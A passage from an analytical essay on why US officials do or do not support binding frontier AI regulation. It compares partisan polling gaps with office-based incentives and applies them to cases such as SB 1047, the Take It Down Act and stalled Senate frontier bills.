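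### How far apart voters are

Republican and Democratic voters disagree much less than their representatives do. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, majorities in both parties supported a "formal review process for the most advanced AI models" before wide release, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* Such a review is close to a binding frontier rule. The pollster Verasight asked how heavily the government should regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports whether people thought the government had done enough. A May 2026 poll in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* asked people to choose between protecting the public and encouraging innovation. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports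 a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run with the Associated Press.

| Source | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Protecting the public should come before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| Verasight | Government should regulate AI significantly | 65% | 54% | 11 points |
| Miami Herald | Government should review the most advanced models before wide release | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
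| Labow | AI in the US is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 points |

The gap between the parties is smallest when a question asks what the government should do and largest when it asks how things are going. A plausible reason is that Republicans are reluctant to criticise Trump by saying the government has done "too little". When Pew Research Center asked in February 2026 how much confidence people had in the government to regulate AI effectively, Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans (*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*). People tend to trust a government run by their own party, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they want regulation.

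Voters of both parties also seem willing to accept some delay. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. If Republicans make up a little over a quarter of adults, only about a third of them would be opposed even if every opponent were a Republican. Transformer's poll for a series on the 2028 election found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, but this result is for voters as a whole and does not measure the gap between the parties.

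The parties differ more on whether to work with other countries. The May poll found that six in ten Democrats wanted the US to coordinate AI regulation with other governments, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans also gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China than Democrats did. A domestic audit law should therefore appeal to Republican voters more than a treaty would.

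Polls differ on which party voters trust more to handle AI. Republicans had a small lead in a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). Two weeks later, Democrats led by 42% to 29% in Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). AP-NORC found the parties almost level, with 23% trusting Democrats, 21% Republicans and 39% neither. Wording probably explains some of the difference, because Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when a voter volunteered it, which encourages people without a firm opinion to pick a party.

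If most Republican voters want regulation, their views cannot explain why so few Republicans in Congress want it. Republican members may be following Trump, their donors or their own beliefs. They may also have noticed that few people choose a candidate because of frontier AI, so ignoring the polls has done them little harm.

### What an office rewards

In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew assumed that members of Congress mainly want to be re-elected and worked out how they would behave. He expected them to spend much of their time on three activities:

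- Advertising makes a member's name familiar and well liked.
- Credit claiming persuades voters that the member personally caused the government to do something they wanted.
- Position taking means making statements that voters like, whether or not anything follows.

*Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025), a working paper on how members communicate, cites recent research showing that they still use similar strategies.

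Senators have difficulty claiming credit for regulating frontier AI. If an audit stops a dangerous release, voters see nothing happen, and no senator can prove that the audit prevented a catastrophe. Taking a position is much easier, because a senator can call for a ban on superintelligence without having to pass one.

The incentives argument extends Mayhew's reasoning about members of Congress to other officials. Its premise is that officials want to keep their office, win a higher one or gain influence in the one they hold. A rule helps them if voters notice it and connect it with them, but hurts them if its cost falls on the donors, employers or taxpayers they depend on. Officials also care about their own authority, so they prefer rules that let them make the decisions themselves. They should therefore be most willing to back a rule when they can claim credit for it, the cost falls on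 people they don't depend on, and it increases their powers or at least doesn't reduce them.

An official's support still may not produce a law. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) explains why with a model. If all 100 senators stood in a line from the one who most wants strict AI rules to the one who least wants them, the 60th would decide whether a bill survives a filibuster, and the 67th would decide whether the Senate can override a veto. In 2027 these two senators will probably both be Republicans. A stricter law passes only if the 60th senator prefers it to the existing law and either the president does too or both chambers can override a veto. The model assumes that legislators vote for whichever outcome they prefer, so it does not depend on party discipline.

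These voters compare a bill with existing law, so state laws can change the result. If California requires outside auditors, a moderate federal law that replaces the requirement becomes more attractive to Trump, even though his views have not changed. But the model places every bill on one scale from weak to strict, and a bill that combines national duties with preemption does not fit neatly on it.

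### Five offices

A president gets much of the credit or blame for the economy, so slowing an industry that drives growth is risky. Executive orders and accords let the president take sole credit, while a statute can impose deadlines and limits that the White House cannot waive. The incentives argument therefore predicts that presidents will prefer to act alone. Biden and Trump both did, but Biden required reports and Trump revoked the requirement. Trump's decision fits the argument poorly, since he gave up a power his office already had. The argument also implies that he should be tempted by the FRONTIER Act, which would let his commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model.

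When a governor regulates an industry based in their state, much of the burden falls on that state, as it would have if Gavin Newsom had signed SB 1047. By November 2026, Newsom was about to leave office and was a likely presidential candidate, so he had more reason to please Democratic primary voters nationally, and his successor would have to deal with the companies. His recommendations that month were much stricter than the AI law he had signed earlier. Ron DeSantis could propose AI rules with less burden on his own state because Florida has no leading frontier developer. Kathy Hochul fits this pattern less well because she also insisted on a weaker bill, even though most leading developers are based in California rather than New York.

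A committee chair can claim credit for a bill by writing it or negotiating its terms, but gets little from a rival's bill that skips the committee. Ted Cruz's objection to Mark Warner's bill protected his committee's role and his own draft, although he gave policy reasons that may have been sincere. Maria Cantwell will have a similar interest in controlling AI bills if she becomes chair in January.

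A majority leader has to keep the party's senators united and protect those facing difficult elections, so the leader has reason to avoid a bill that divides the party, even one the leader likes. John Thune helped negotiate a frontier AI bill but would not promise it a vote. Chuck Schumer held forums on AI as majority leader in 2023, but no frontier AI law followed. A Republican and a Democrat both showed interest without passing anything, which is modest evidence that the office matters.

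A party out of power can ask for strict rules without being responsible for their costs. Democrats were out of power in October, when Mills and Curi reported that the party was using anxiety about AI as a rallying cry. Since the election, Trahan has argued that voters backed AI guardrails and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. That argument helps Democrats claim a mandate, but it also lets voters judge them on whether they deliver the guardrails.

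### The Take It Down Act

A Republican-controlled Congress passed a binding AI rule in the Take It Down Act of 2025. Anyone who knowingly publishes real or realistic AI-generated sexual images of a person without their consent faces up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't.

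The Act suited nearly everyone whose support it needed. Victims could describe their experiences alongside its sponsors, and Melania Trump campaigned for it, which gave the president some of the credit. Most of the burden fell on people who post the images and on platforms, several of which supported the Act. Enforcing it also required no new agency.

Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the Take It Down Act in the Senate, but the following year they failed to agree on a frontier bill with Thune. Their parties had not changed, so party alone cannot explain the different outcomes. The frontier bill had different costs and benefits because it would have made powerful companies pay to prevent an event that might never happen. But the Take It Down Act was also simpler to write and did not require a fight over state laws.

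The Act shows that Republicans will regulate a harmful use of AI when the victims are easy to identify. It is weaker evidence about rules for frontier models, because it does not require developers to test a model or disclose anything about it. The parties' cooperation on other AI bills has also been narrow. *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why*, an analysis by the Washington consultancy Penta, notes that a House committee passed an AI security bill 29 to 0 in June 2026, but warns that such coalitions could break up when members move from disclosure to enforcement.

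### How the two explanations fit the cases

The table compares the simplest version of each explanation. The party explanation predicts that Democrats will support binding rules and Republicans will resist them. The office explanation predicts that officials will seek credit, avoid burdening the people they depend on, and protect their own powers.

| Case | Party predicts | Office predicts | What happened | Better fit |
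|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | A Democrat imposes a rule | A president uses existing powers | Binding order | Both |
| SB 1047, 2024 | A Democratic governor signs it | A governor protects a local industry | Veto | Office |
| Repeal of Biden's order, 2025 | A Republican ends the duty | A president keeps a useful power | Repeal | Party |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Republicans resist it | Both parties back a popular rule with low costs | Passed almost unanimously | Office |
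| Republican governors and the moratorium, 2025 | They follow their party's leaders | They defend their states' powers | 17 opposed it | Office |
| Utah's frontier bill, 2026 | Republicans follow Trump | State legislators use their own powers | Bill failed | Party |
| Thune and Cruz's frontier talks, 2026 | They refuse new federal powers | They shape a bill they control | Wrote a draft, then stalled | Partly each |
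| Cruz and Warner's bill, 2026 | A Republican objects | A chair protects his own bill | Bill blocked | Both |
| White House accord, 2026 | A Republican avoids binding rules | A president takes credit and keeps discretion | Voluntary accord | Both |

Party fits two of these cases better than office does, but Trump was directly involved in both. He revoked Biden's order himself, and his White House opposed the Utah bill. The apparent influence of the Republican Party could therefore be Trump's own influence. Nobody can separate the two yet, because no other Republican has been president since frontier models became a major political issue.

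Office predicts support better than party does in three cases, but one of them, the Take It Down Act, did not concern frontier developers. The governors' opposition to the moratorium is more informative because they publicly disagreed with their own party's leaders in Congress. But they were defending states' right to regulate, and many had no plans for a law on frontier developers.

### Problems with the incentives argument

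Supporters of the argument can easily make it fit any outcome after the event. If Trump signed a binding law, they could say he wanted the credit, and if he vetoed it, they could say he was protecting the economy or his own discretion. Newsom's 2024 veto and his strict 2026 recommendations both seem to confirm the argument, but only because the explanation relies on different incentives each time.

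Predictions made in advance would test the argument more fairly. Xavier Becerra will govern a state that depends on the AI industry, so if the argument is right, he will try to weaken the Assure Act before signing it. If he accepts compulsory outside auditors without asking for concessions, that will be evidence against the argument. The argument also implies that Cantwell will be willing to accept less than her October framework once she can negotiate a bill with a real chance of passing.

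There are also too few cases to reach a firm conclusion, and they are not independent. Hochul had California's law to refer to when she rewrote New York's, and Trump influenced nearly every decision by Republicans in Congress. Josh Hawley wanted compulsory federal testing while many other Republican senators did not, so being a senator does not explain his position. His beliefs, or his judgement of what Missouri's voters want, probably matter more.

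The behaviour of parties out of power makes both explanations harder to test. Republicans voted repeatedly to repeal Barack Obama's health care law while he was president, and he vetoed a repeal bill in January 2016. When they controlled Congress and the presidency in 2017, even a narrower repeal failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51. Some Republicans had been willing to vote for repeal only when it could not become law.

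Democrats may be doing something similar with AI. NOTUS recorded their views while they were in the minority, and from January they will still be able to vote for strict bills that are unlikely to take effect because Trump can veto them. Some Republicans also made more ambitious proposals while Biden was president, such as Hawley's plan for licensing and Mitt Romney's for oversight. Hawley kept pressing for binding rules after his party took power, which makes his support more credible.

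The states provide better evidence about Democrats, because Democrats there could pass laws and had to accept the consequences. They enacted binding rules, so they still supported regulation when they held power. However, their demands before a bill reached the governor did not reliably predict how strict the final law would be.
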